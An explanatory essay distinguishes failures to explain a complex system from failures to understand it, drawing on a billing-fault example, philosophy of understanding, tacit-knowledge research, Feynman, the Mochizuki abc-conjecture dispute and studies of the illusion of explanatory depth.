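# Failing to explain a complex system and failing to understand it: experts, developers and teams

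## Four meanings of "nobody understands how it works"

People have long said that nobody understands how certain complicated machines work. They have said it about telephone networks and operating systems, and in recent years they have said it most often about large neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The remark can mean either that experts understand the machine but cannot put that understanding into words, or that even its makers do not know why it behaves as it does. Philosophers have studied what understanding is and whether groups can have it, and software engineers have long experience of systems too large for one person to understand.

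A short exchange in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing society's magazine, illustrates most of the difficulty. In January 2023, the computer scientist Matt Welsh argued in an opinion essay there that trained models would replace most hand-written programs. In passing, he wrote that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". In the slides for his ACM talk *End of Programming*, he called this a "dirty secret". As an example, he said that no one had designed language models to do "chain of thought" reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps, and that researchers had discovered it by experiment.

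*The End Is Not Clear*, in the magazine's July issue, contains a reply from a London reader, W.B. Langdon, and a response from Welsh. They disagreed about whether any of this sets AI apart. Langdon argued that no one person understands a large computer system either, and that no team does. Staff leave, he wrote, so the team that wrote a system may no longer exist, and the team that maintains it does not fully understand it. Such systems can exceed a billion lines of code, and the world uses them every day and profits from them. Welsh answered that a person can read a program's source code, by hand or with analysis tools, unless someone deliberately made it obscure. A large AI model, he wrote, is "essentially just a bunch of floating point numbers", and he compared inspecting one to studying the brain's connections under an electron microscope.

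The two positions are compatible because Langdon wrote about what people do understand, while Welsh wrote about what they could come to understand if they looked. A billion lines of legible code may well include millions that nobody now employed has read. Langdon also relies on the word "fully", which Welsh had not used, and gives no example or measurement in support. Welsh did not say whether his "nobody" covered teams as well as individuals. How far the comparison between software and neural networks holds is a separate question, which depends partly on how much interpretability research can find out about the inner workings of trained networks.

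Robin K. Hill, a lecturer in computer science at the University of Wyoming, objected to Welsh on different grounds. In *Bigger than a Blackbox*, a post on the magazine's blog, Hill asked what it would mean to understand a large model. With an image classifier that recognises dogs, for example, people look inside for nodes that stand for a wet nose, ears or fur, fail to find them, and conclude that the classifier is a mystery. Hill saw no reason why a network should use the features that people name. People may not use them either. Someone who mentions ears and fur may be going by the gait or the tilt of the head. On this view deep learning is a "white box", open to inspection throughout, whose results do not fit familiar concepts. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the procedure itself is hidden, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to know why the classifier failed on one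 particular photograph.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that nobody understands a system may be making any of these claims:

- An expert understands the system but cannot say what she understands.
- An expert does say it, but the listener cannot follow.
- No individual understands the whole system, although a team may.
- Neither any individual nor the team understands it.

It is an explanation failure when an expert understands the system but can't put that understanding into words, or when the listener can't follow the explanation. It is a comprehension failure when neither the individuals nor the team understand the system. Whether it is also a comprehension failure when no individual understands the whole system depends on whether a team can understand something that none of its members does, and philosophers disagree about that.

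Writers easily slip from one of these meanings to another. *Engineers and Technological Literacy* (Newberry, 2007) quotes the engineer Louis Bucciarelli, who was confident that no single individual knows how all the ingredients of a telephone system work together. His claim about individuals leaves open what the telephone companies collectively know. Langdon moved from "no one person" to "no team" in consecutive sentences, though the second claim is far stronger and needs its own support.

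People also sometimes use the phrase for a weaker complaint. Tanglao (2026), in *Since the world wide phone system nobody knows how the whole system*, reposts the conclusion of an essay by Lorin Hochstein, who writes about complex systems. Hochstein agrees with Bucciarelli that knowledge of such technologies is always partial, and expects AI to make matters worse. He also observes that many software developers have fundamentally wrong mental models of processors and operating systems. But these developers only build on top of processors. The engineers who designed a processor may understand it very well, so the developers' mistakes do not show that nobody does.

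### A program that charges twice

An invented example helps distinguish the four claims. A company's program bills its subscribers every night at 1:30. On the autumn night when the clocks go back, it charges all of them twice.

Three facts together produce the fault. At 2:00 the clocks go back to 1:00, so 1:30 occurs twice, and the scheduler, which starts jobs at set times, runs the billing job again. Each run gets a new identifier, which the program attaches to the batch of charges it sends out. The payment service rejects a batch as a duplicate only if its identifier matches one it has already accepted, so it accepts the second batch.

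Three engineers each know one fact. The scheduler engineer knows that the 1:30 job runs twice that night, and assumes that something later in the process catches duplicates. The billing engineer knows about the new identifiers, and assumes that the job runs once a night. The payments engineer knows exactly what the safeguard checks, and assumes that a repeated run would keep its old identifier. Each part does what its own engineer expects, but none of the three could have predicted the double charge from their own knowledge.

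### What it takes to understand the fault

Kenneth Boyd, a philosopher who works on knowledge in groups, sets out a minimal conception of understanding that most parties to the debate could accept. According to Boyd, in *Group Understanding*, a person who understands why something is so must meet three conditions:

- Representation: the person has in mind the thing to be understood and the reasons that support it.
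- Getting it right: the thing is true, or the person's representation accurately mirrors reality.
- Grasping: the person grasps how the reasons bear on the thing they support.

Boyd takes these conditions to be necessary and leaves open whether they are sufficient. In the billing case, a manager who blames the double charge on a hacker has a representation, but it is wrong. A new employee who memorizes the three facts as separate items has a correct representation but has not yet grasped anything.

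Grasping is the hardest of the three to define. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, illustrates it with a woman whose knee jostles a café table, spilling her coffee. Someone who was not there can learn from a reliable witness that the jostling caused the spill, and so know the cause, without knowing whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. A person who understands the spill can answer such questions because she sees what determines whether the coffee spills. Similarly, Grimm holds that understanding a whole system, such as the New York subway, consists in grasping how its parts depend on one another.

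According to Boyd, the philosopher Alison Hills describes grasping as a set of six abilities, which makes the idea specific enough to test someone on it.

| Ability | What it would be for the double charge |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation | Follow a colleague's account of how the three facts combine |
| Explain it in one's own words | Give that account without reciting the incident report |
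| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Predict the double charge from the three facts, before the clocks change |
| Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons | Predict another double charge if the job crashes after sending its batch and an operator restarts it |
| Give the right explanation of the outcome | Start from the double charge and trace it to the three facts |
| Give the right explanation of a similar outcome | Hear of a double charge one night in June and look for a restart by hand |

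Moving the job to 4:30 avoids the clock change, but the fault can still come back if the job restarts after a crash. An engineer who has learned only that "it was the clock change" will make that move and consider the problem solved. One who understands how the facts fit together will see the remaining risk and might build the identifier from the billing date, so that a second batch on the same date carries the same identifier and the payment service rejects it.

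As Boyd reports the view, a person who grasps something can do "some or all" of these things, so explaining it in one's own words may not be required. If it were, an expert who couldn't explain something would by definition not understand it. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, grants that it seems a hallmark of understanding that people can typically articulate it, which is presumably why people doubt experts who can't explain what they know. But "typically" allows for exceptions. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* proposes the range and precision of a person's correct predictions as a rough measure of understanding, one criterion among several. It also allows that someone may predict how a thing will behave, or handle it well, without being able to make that knowledge explicit.

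Understanding an engineered system means having a correct enough picture of why it behaves as it does, and being able to use that picture to predict, diagnose and change its behavior.

### Correct enough, and for what purpose

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding only has to be "correct enough". Boyd assumes that nobody can understand something false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a range of views on how much truth understanding a whole subject requires. The strictest would require all of a person's beliefs about the subject to be true, so an expert with one minor mistaken belief would not understand it. The most lenient could count a coherent delusion as understanding. The philosopher Catherine Elgin drew attention to cases between these extremes. Copernicus held that the Earth travels round the sun in a circle. Kepler corrected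 the circle to an ellipse, and later astronomers corrected Kepler. Copernicus was wrong about something central to his theory, yet it is natural to say he understood the planets better than earlier astronomers did. Similarly, developers often have a picture of their program that is wrong in places but good enough to find most faults.

Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on what a person has to do. Surfing Complexity's *Active knowledge* (2023) retells how Bucciarelli, an engineer, came to this thought at a conference. A sociologist reported that fewer than 20 percent of people know how their telephone works, and Bucciarelli began to wonder whether he did. He could dial a number and roughly picture the diaphragm and coil in the handset. He also wondered whether the sociologist knew how the network routes long-distance calls or suppresses echoes, what repair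 crews do up the pole, or how regulation and capital investment keep the service going. He decided that what matters is knowing how to act on the telephone and react to it, according to one's needs and responsibilities.

This definition would be too generous without its mention of responsibilities, since anyone who can make a call would then know how the telephone works. A caller only has to place calls, but a developer has to repair and alter what other people rely on, which requires knowing much more. Competence of one kind also doesn't guarantee the others. Newberry, an engineering professor, can explain in theoretical detail how most systems of a car work, but puts "blind faith" in the mechanic when his own car breaks down. He adds that engineers deliberately limit what they need to know. They prefer components that are complicated inside and simple outside, and treat each as a black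 box, learning its inputs and outputs and leaving the rest to someone else.

The company's accountant understands the billing program in this limited way. She knows that the charges go out every night and which report lists them, which is enough for her to rely on the program and notice when the totals look wrong, but not to change a line of it safely. An engineer who wants to reword the invoices needs to know little more than she does, but one who wants to change how the program assigns identifiers needs all three facts. Langdon's claim that no team "fully" understands its software is probably true of any large system if "fully" means well enough for every purpose anyone might have, so we learn little from it about a particular system. A narrower question, such as whether a team understands its billing program well enough to change the identifiers safely, can be answered.

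### The four claims in the billing office

Suppose first that a veteran operator understands the fault but cannot explain it. Every autumn she suspends the billing job for the night, and when colleagues ask why, she says it "goes funny". This could be a habit left over from one bad night years ago. Her colleagues can find out by watching her in a situation she has not met before. If the job crashes and she checks what has already reached the payment service before restarting it, she is drawing a similar conclusion from similar reasons, and they have grounds to credit her with understanding she cannot put into words.

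Suppose instead that one engineer has come to understand the whole billing program and explains it to the finance director, who has never heard of a batch identifier and gets lost at the second step. The engineer can predict the fault and repair it, but the director may still say that nobody understands the program. The director cannot follow the explanation, and a diagram or an hour of background might be enough to change that.

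The claim that no individual understands the whole is true of the three engineers as the case first described them. Between them, they know every fact that the explanation needs, so they meet the conditions of representation and getting it right, at least in scattered form. The difficulty is with grasping, because no one has seen how the facts bear on one another. Some philosophers would say that the team does not understand the fault until enough of its members do. Others hold that a team's understanding need not depend only on what its members understand, and others that talk of groups understanding anything is a figure of speech. If the engineers compare notes and one of them sees the connection, that would not settle the argument, because an individual would then understand the fault and the claim would no longer be true. The harder case is a team that reliably passes each question to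 the right person and arrives at correct predictions and repairs while no member ever holds the whole explanation.

In a variation of this example, the payments engineer left two years ago, and the people who remain believe that the payment service rejects any second charge to the same customer on the same day. Neither the individuals nor the team understand why the program charges twice. Pooling their beliefs makes things worse, because those beliefs imply that a double charge cannot happen. This is a comprehension failure, and better communication within the team won't fix it. Someone has to read the payment service's code or send it a test batch and see what it does.

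Welsh's point about source code applies here. The rule about repeated identifiers is written in the payment service's code, where an engineer could find it in an afternoon, so the team's failure is temporary. It is still a real failure, because nobody on the team knew the rule on the night of the double charge, though it was just as readable then. A stronger thesis is that developers fail to understand some of their own systems even after examining them.

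## Understanding a system without being able to explain it

The veteran operator in the billing office, who suspends the job every autumn because it "goes funny", may understand more than she can say. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called knowledge that people can use but cannot fully state "tacit knowledge". "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His favourite example was recognising a face, which people can do in a crowd of thousands without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he worked out the rule cyclists follow to stay upright. They turn towards the side on which they are starting to fall, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn varies inversely with the square of the speed. Cyclists do this without having heard of the rule, and learning the rule does not teach anyone to ride.

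A skilled cyclist may have no idea why a bicycle stays up. Tacit knowledge matters here only if someone can also know tacitly why a system behaves as it does. The blog post *Human black boxes* (2023) suggests this is common, and gives the example of a soccer coach who has watched more than 10,000 hours of the game. The coach has a good sense of what is happening on the pitch but cannot necessarily explain it in simple terms.

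### Why experts leave things out

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), each hard to explain for a different reason. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could state but does not, perhaps because she wants to keep it secret, assumes the listener already has it, or has never noticed that she relies on it. Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the way human bodies and brains work. A physicist can write down the rule for balancing a bicycle, but no rider can calculate fast enough to use it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by living there. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, where a rider has to know what drivers in that city expect of one another.

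Most of what an engineer leaves unsaid about a program is probably relational, since understanding a program takes no physical skill and its rules are already written down. Relational knowledge can still be very hard to uncover. In the early 1970s Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded from published papers alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built a working laser. The laser turned out to need short electrical leads between two of its components. Some early builders had used short leads without knowing that the length mattered, so they could not have told others about this requirement even if they had wanted to.

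Practice also makes knowledge harder to explain, because steps that once took attention become automatic. *What Skilled Typists Don't Know About the QWERTY Keyboard* (Kristy Snyder and colleagues, 2014) reports a study in which 100 people took a typing test and then had 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a blank keyboard. They averaged 72 words a minute with 94 percent accuracy, but placed only about 15 of the 26 letters correctly.

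The best measurements of what experts omit come from surgery. Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers then interviewed those three surgeons and three others using cognitive task analysis, in which an interviewer takes an expert through a task and keeps asking what she does, how she does it, and how she decides. The researchers compiled a list of 46 items from the interviews and checked the teaching sessions against it.

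| Kind of item | Number on the list | Average share the teachers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The teachers explained how to carry out an action only 13 percent of the time. They were competent surgeons who were trying to teach, but on average they left out most of the decisions. The sample was only three teachers, and students could have seen some actions without being told about them. The list also came from what surgeons said in interviews, so a step that none of the six mentioned could not count as an omission.

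Even an expert who can state every step may misjudge what the listener needs. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would take to learn some tasks on a mobile phone. The experts guessed about 13 minutes, but the beginners needed about half an hour. People with moderate experience predicted better than the experts did, and prompting the experts to remember their own first attempts hardly helped. In a doctoral study at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton (1990) had people tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to name half of the songs, but the listeners named 3 out of 120. A tapper hears the tune in her head and finds it hard to imagine hearing only the taps.

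Neither experiment measured explanation directly. Hinds's experts predicted how long novices would take to do a task, and Newton's tappers could not use words or respond to a puzzled look. But in both experiments, knowledgeable people underestimated how hard the task would be for others, and an expert who makes that mistake with a listener has little reason to slow down or start with more basic material.

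### Feynman's freshman lecture

A popular maxim contradicts all this: if you can't explain it, you don't understand it. People often credit it to the physicist Richard Feynman. The nearest thing to a source is a story his colleague David Goodstein tells in *Richard P. Feynman, Teacher*. According to Goodstein, Feynman judged whether physicists really understood something by whether he could present it to first-year students. Goodstein once asked him why particles with spin one-half, such as electrons, obey Fermi-Dirac statistics, which among other things forbid two of them to occupy the same state. Feynman promised to prepare a freshman lecture on it. A few days later he told Goodstein he couldn't do it and concluded, "That means we really don't understand it."

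His conclusion needs several premises:

1. Anyone who understands why something is so has an explanation of it in mind.
2. Anyone who has an explanation in mind can put it into words.
3. Anyone who can put it into words can find words that a willing beginner will follow.
4. Feynman could not find such words for the rule about spin one-half.
5. So Feynman did not understand the rule.
6. If Feynman did not understand it, no physicist did.

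Premise 3 is the weakest. A beginner may lack years of preparation that the explanation depends on, and an expert may misjudge the beginner, as Hinds's experts did. Goodstein's own article contains a counterexample. When Feynman taught his introductory course in the early 1960s, an alarming number of undergraduates stopped coming, and professors and graduate students took their places. Goodstein thinks the explanations were really for Feynman's colleagues. Feynman's trouble reaching the undergraduates doesn't suggest that he failed to understand elementary mechanics.

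The example is also awkward because physicists did have an explanation of the rule. Wolfgang Pauli had published a proof in 1940, using relativity and quantum field theory. Feynman knew this, and in his printed lectures he concluded only that the lack of a simple explanation probably meant physicists did not have a *complete* understanding of the principle. That claim is easier to defend, because someone can follow a long proof line by line and still not see why the result had to be true, and so lack a complete understanding of it.

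Feynman also had a better reason for his test than the maxim suggests, because he had already explained a great deal of physics at the freshman level. When he could not do this for one topic, his audience and his teaching ability were not the obvious causes. If an engineer who has never explained anything well fails to explain a system, that is very weak evidence that the engineer doesn't understand it.

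### Lipton's cases and Khalifa's reply

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued against the first two premises in *Understanding Without Explanation*, an essay published posthumously in 2009. He identified understanding with the knowledge that a good explanation gives: knowledge of causes, of what had to happen, of what could have happened, or of how separate things fit a common pattern. He then looked for people who gain this knowledge in some other way.

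Two of Lipton's cases involve tacit knowledge. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may come to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, without being able to say why. A scientist who has become expert at using a complicated machine may likewise know a lot about what causes what inside it without being able to state it. Lipton held that understanding can be tacit but an explanation has to be explicit.

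In other cases the person can say everything she knows, but what she says is not an explanation. Galileo asked what would happen if heavier bodies fell faster and someone tied a light body to a heavy one. The light body should slow the heavy one, yet the pair is heavier than either body and so should fall faster than both. The contradiction shows that the speed of fall cannot depend on weight, but it does not show what the speed does depend on. Lipton also imagined a boxing match in which Baker, the better boxer, has agreed to lose in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. The agreement did not cause the result, but a spectator who knows only about the agreement understands something about why Able won, because Able would have won even without the lucky punch.

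Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, accepts that all of these people understand something, but argues that explanation is still the ideal by which to measure them. In his view, whatever someone understands without an explanation, some correct and reasonably good explanation would give her that understanding and more. The spectator would understand the fight better if she also knew about the punch. Galileo's argument rules out a wrong explanation, but someone who knew the forces acting on a falling body could do the same and would also know the cause.

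For tacit knowledge, Khalifa imagines Dan, who knows that flipping a switch starts and stops an oscillator but has no words for either object. Emily knows everything Dan knows and can also put it into words. If explaining requires words, Emily knows more than Dan, because she also knows which sentences describe the causes at work. If it doesn't, Dan can explain the device by flipping the switch in front of an audience, much as a person who cannot speak can explain it in sign language. Dan then has an explanation, so Lipton can't use his case as an example of understanding without one.

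Khalifa's argument works, but it supports the maxim less than it may seem to. Emily's advantage over Dan seems to be knowledge of English more than knowledge of oscillators. Khalifa answers that expression and understanding are hard to separate, as teachers know from students who complain that their essays don't reflect how deeply they understand. More importantly, he compares Dan with Emily, who knows everything Dan knows and can also put it into words. Such a pair is rare in offices, which instead have an operator who can keep the machine running but can't explain it and a fluent colleague who has read the manual. The ideal of explanation does not rank either of them above the other.

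Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, defends the link between understanding and explanation by asking why people have the concept of understanding. Nobody can work out everything alone, so people need to know whom to ask, and Hannon proposes that they say "she understands why" to identify good explainers. Barney seems an obvious counterexample, because he saw how the milk got on the floor but can neither speak nor write. Hannon answers that Barney must at least be able to explain it to himself, and that he might show others what happened. If he could do neither, he would not understand. The proposal also fits the case of Feynman's undergraduates, because Hannon allows the standard for a good explainer to vary with the audience, so the same person may meet it in a school classroom but not at a meeting of specialists.

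Once Barney's explanation can be private and wordless, however, Hannon's view is close to Lipton's, and an outsider can't check the explanation by listening. People also use the word "understands" to pick out who can fix something. When a machine breaks down at night, they want to know who understands it so they can call her to repair it, and they may not care whether she can say how. Hannon leaves practical know-how out of his account, but a developer's understanding of why a program fails is hard to separate from her ability to repair it. For engineered systems, the maxim is therefore false as a general rule. An inability to explain is evidence against understanding, but how strong that evidence is depends on how hard the person has tried to explain and to whom.

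### How much really cannot be stated

Accepting every claim to inexpressible knowledge would also be a mistake. Such a claim spares the expert the work of finding the words, and it protects a mistaken belief from refutation. Experts who make it may not have tried very hard to explain what they know, or may never have imagined what it is like to lack the skill.

The surgeons' results support this suspicion. The experts described 44 percent of the items on the list before prompting and 66 percent with it, so interviewers could recover much of what the experts had left out by asking the right questions. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions under pressure, reports a similar case in *Sources of Power* (1998). A fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed, and attributed the decision to extrasensory perception. When Klein questioned him, it emerged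 that the fire had not responded to water as a small kitchen fire should, the living room was too hot, and the fire was too quiet. The fire was burning in the basement beneath the crew, which explained all three signs.

Still, even with trained interviewers, a third of the surgeons' list was missing from any one expert's account. An account put together afterwards may also be a plausible story rather than the real basis of the decision, so an interviewer has to test it on other cases. A sensible policy is for a team to conclude that something "can't be put into words" only after good questioning.

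### Signs an outsider can use

Suppose a manager has questioned the operator at length and still has no explanation. He cannot judge the program himself, so he needs evidence other than her words to tell whether she understands it but cannot explain it.

He can ask the operator for specific predictions, which he should write down before the event. They should concern situations she has not met, such as a restart after a crash, because memory alone would let her predict trouble on the night the clocks change. But people can predict correctly without understanding. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the positions of planets fairly well for more than a thousand years, and Lipton's spectator would have bet on the right boxer for the wrong reason. Daniel Kahneman and Klein, who began with opposite opinions of expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive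 Expertise* (2009) that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had prompt feedback. A program that runs every night meets both conditions better than a stock market does.

Understanding is harder to fake when repairing or modifying a system, because the person has to predict what a change will do, and the result shows whether she was right. But technicians can fix many faults by restarting the machine or replacing parts until the trouble stops. A manager learns more by asking for a change that nobody has made before and then checking for side effects. An operator who can alter the billing schedule without breaking the monthly report has shown more understanding than one who always gets the job running again by morning.

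Someone testing two experts can put the same new cases to each of them separately. If they disagree about what will happen, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, since two people who learned from the same teacher or manual will share the mistakes they were taught, as astrologers can when they agree about a horoscope.

The last sign is whether other people can learn from the expert by working alongside her. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes such a case. Physicists in Moscow had reported measurements of how long sapphire crystals keep vibrating once set in motion. For about twenty years no Western laboratory could match the figures by working from the Russians' papers, and outsiders had reason to doubt them. A group in Glasgow confirmed that the Russians were right after the two teams had exchanged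 visits and worked at the bench together.

An apprentice can also pick up only a ritual or loyalty to the master. The Glasgow result is good evidence because the visitors later obtained the measurement with a crystal in their own laboratory. The manager should therefore give the operator's apprentice the same tests of prediction and repair while the operator is on holiday. If the apprentice passes, the operator had something to teach. If several willing apprentices fail, the manager has some reason to doubt the operator's understanding, though she may only be a poor teacher.

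### Mochizuki's proof

These signs work well for machines, because a machine runs or fails to run regardless of how anyone explains it. A mathematical proof can't be tested this way, so the question can stay open for a long time, as it has in the dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's work.

In August 2012 Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, released four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide any of the three. Usually *d* is larger than *c*, but in 5 + 27 = 32 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *d* is only 30. The conjecture states that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have *c* > *d*<sup>1+ε</sup>.

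The papers rest on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), a large theory of Mochizuki's own with its own vocabulary and a long series of earlier papers behind it. Few people could read them. Within months, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that this was Mochizuki's problem, not his readers'. In O'Neil's view, proof is social, so whoever claims a proof has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand it.

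In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German mathematicians, spent several days in Kyoto discussing Mochizuki's work with him and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded that the argument breaks down in the third paper, between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and that no small change would fix it. The corollary compares two quantities. According to Scholze and Stix, putting them on a common scale introduces a factor so large that the resulting inequality proves nothing useful. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the work and had treated as identical objects that his theory has to keep distinct.

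The dispute continued after the papers were published in 2021. They appeared in a journal of Mochizuki's own institute, of which he was chief editor, though he took no part in the decision. Fesenko's *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes* defends the choice of journal, arguing that 90 percent of the world's experts in anabelian geometry, the field on which the theory draws most, work in Japan. If so, the people best able to judge the proof also tend to be close to its author, which makes their agreement less independent. Kirti Joshi's *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) takes a third position, that Mochizuki correctly guessed that a theory of this kind exists but that his methods are not adequate to prove it.

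A team of a little more than ten mathematicians has made the most careful attempt to find out which kind of failure this is. They want to translate the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The team includes Hoshi, who has worked with Mochizuki for years, and outsiders with no stake in the theory. Its interim report (Project LANA, 2026) describes week-long meetings, beginning in February 2025, at which members kept running into the same obstacle, which they came to call the "wall". Mochizuki calculates one quantity in two ways, directly and by a long detour through weaker structures, and his argument works only if the two calculations are compatible. The team could not reconstruct a proof that they are.

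The report agrees with Scholze and Stix that their diagram is inconsistent and that repairing it would ruin the result, but argues that Mochizuki's proof does not go through that diagram. The compatibility he does need is "not manifestly false", but the team has no proof of it. Many members, though not all, think the original paper contains no proof that could be formalised. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the official summary from July, says that the obstacle may be a real gap in the mathematics, or that the members may not yet understand the theory deeply enough. These two possibilities nearly match the distinction between explanation failure and comprehension failure.

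Mochizuki himself has taken up Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents it as a means of communication as well as verification, which fits his view that the problem is communicating the theory. Adam Topaz, a member of LANA, wrote the outline of the argument in Lean up to the disputed point, and Mochizuki's group responded with code meant to fill it in. Their code still leaves many parts as black boxes, and the LANA team does not think it gets past the disputed point.

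Two of the signs therefore point against Mochizuki so far. Experts outside his circle do not agree with him, and capable people who have questioned him and worked with one of his closest colleagues have not managed to reproduce the step. The sapphire measurements suggest that this is not decisive, even after fourteen years. But the comparison gives him limited support, because the physicists in Moscow could know how to get a measurement without being able to write it all down, whereas a mathematician who claims a proof claims that the steps can be written down. If Mochizuki has knowledge that would close the gap, it is relational in Collins's sense, and persistent questioning ought to bring it out. He may understand why the conjecture is true, but on the present evidence he has not given a proof that others can check.

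Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture with the company's model Claude. He released the statements of the results in Lean first, with the proofs to follow. A proof by another route would show that Mochizuki was right about the conjecture, as Lipton's spectator was right about the winner. Mathematicians would still have to find out whether his reasons were good, because such a proof would not settle whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

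## Explaining a system without understanding it

While teaching physics in Rio de Janeiro in the early 1950s, Richard Feynman met students who could explain polarised light without understanding it. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he recalls that they could state the angle at which reflected light becomes completely polarised, and the direction of its polarisation. But when he told them to look at the bay through a polarising filter and turn it, they were amazed to find that light reflected off the water was polarised. They had memorised the explanation without realising that it applied to anything they could see.

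An engineer can explain a system without understanding it by repeating a design document that she has never checked against the program. Listeners who know less than she does may not notice, and she may not notice either. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* points out that a sense of understanding is not the same as understanding, and people can easily have one without the other.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

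*The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), by the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, describes the best-known experiments on this problem. They found that people overestimate how deeply they can explain how things work, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with sample explanations of a crossbow illustrating shallow, partial and deep understanding. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, they then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They rated themselves again, answered a question they could get right only if they knew the mechanism, and later read an expert's explanation.

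In Cook's interview *You Do Not Think Alone*, the psychologist Steven Sloman said the average first rating was about the middle of the scale. Ratings fell after people tried to explain the items and rose again after they read the expert's text.

People's ratings of their own understanding usually fall only modestly after they try to explain a system. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices and explain one of them. The average rating for the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60, so most people did not conclude that they knew nothing. Both ratings are self-assessments, so the experiment shows that people revised their opinion of their understanding, but not that the revised opinion was accurate.

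### Why a zipper is harder to judge than a capital city

Rozenblit and Keil found that people's ratings of their own knowledge dropped much less for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films than for devices. Ratings did not drop for procedures such as cooking pasta. They suggested several reasons. A person trying to name a capital finds out at once whether she knows it, and most people have retold a film to a friend. Few people have ever tried to explain a zipper, so they have rarely found that they couldn't. It is also hard to tell when such an explanation is complete.

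People may also mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how they work together. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, people overestimated their understanding most for devices with many visible parts and few hidden ones. If this carries over to software, readable source code could make programmers more overconfident, since they can see all of a file's parts by scrolling through it.

Another reason is that "how it works" is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works while trying to pair a phone with it wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. People who rate their understanding of a zipper may likewise be thinking of what it does. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) tested this on 83 students in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, telling some of them from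 the start to rate their knowledge of the physical workings. The illusion shrank for a zipper and disappeared for a hand-operated air pump.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also suspected that people knew more than they managed to write down. To try to bring out this knowledge, they had some students compare each device with similar things before explaining it, but the explanations remained shallow. This suggests that much of the problem lies in how people interpret the first question, and that they really do know little about the mechanism. The accountant in the billing office could honestly say that she understands the billing program, but she would answer differently if asked how the payment service recognises a duplicate batch.

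### What later experiments changed

*Understanding, fast and shallow* cites reports of the illusion in experts as well as novices. In one, Matthew Fisher and Keil found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject, apparently because they had forgotten more than they realised. A programmer may likewise overestimate how well she can explain code she wrote two years ago.

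Meyers and colleagues found that people's ratings also fell for the five devices they had not explained, from 3.99 to 3.45. This casts doubt on the usual account of why ratings fall, which is that trying to explain a zipper, for example, shows people the gaps in their knowledge of zippers. In two further experiments, some participants explained nothing and instead copied out a description of a bedroom.

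| What people did between ratings | Drop, second experiment | Drop, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Explained this item | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Explained a different item | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Copied out a description of a bedroom | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Part of the drop thus comes from being asked twice, and part from a general loss of confidence that spreads even between unrelated topics, such as from speedometers to snow. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* also found that the drop spread to unexplained devices, and that some of it lasted for a week. People may not need to write an explanation for their confidence to drop. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes experiments in which people became less overconfident after reflecting on whether they could explain something. Five seconds worked as well as twenty, so they were probably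 not composing explanations in their heads.

Wilson also mentions a statistical explanation for the fall in ratings, regression to the mean. First ratings that are too high or too low by chance tend to move towards the average the second time. But this should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it cannot explain why the average falls unless researchers select items with high first ratings.

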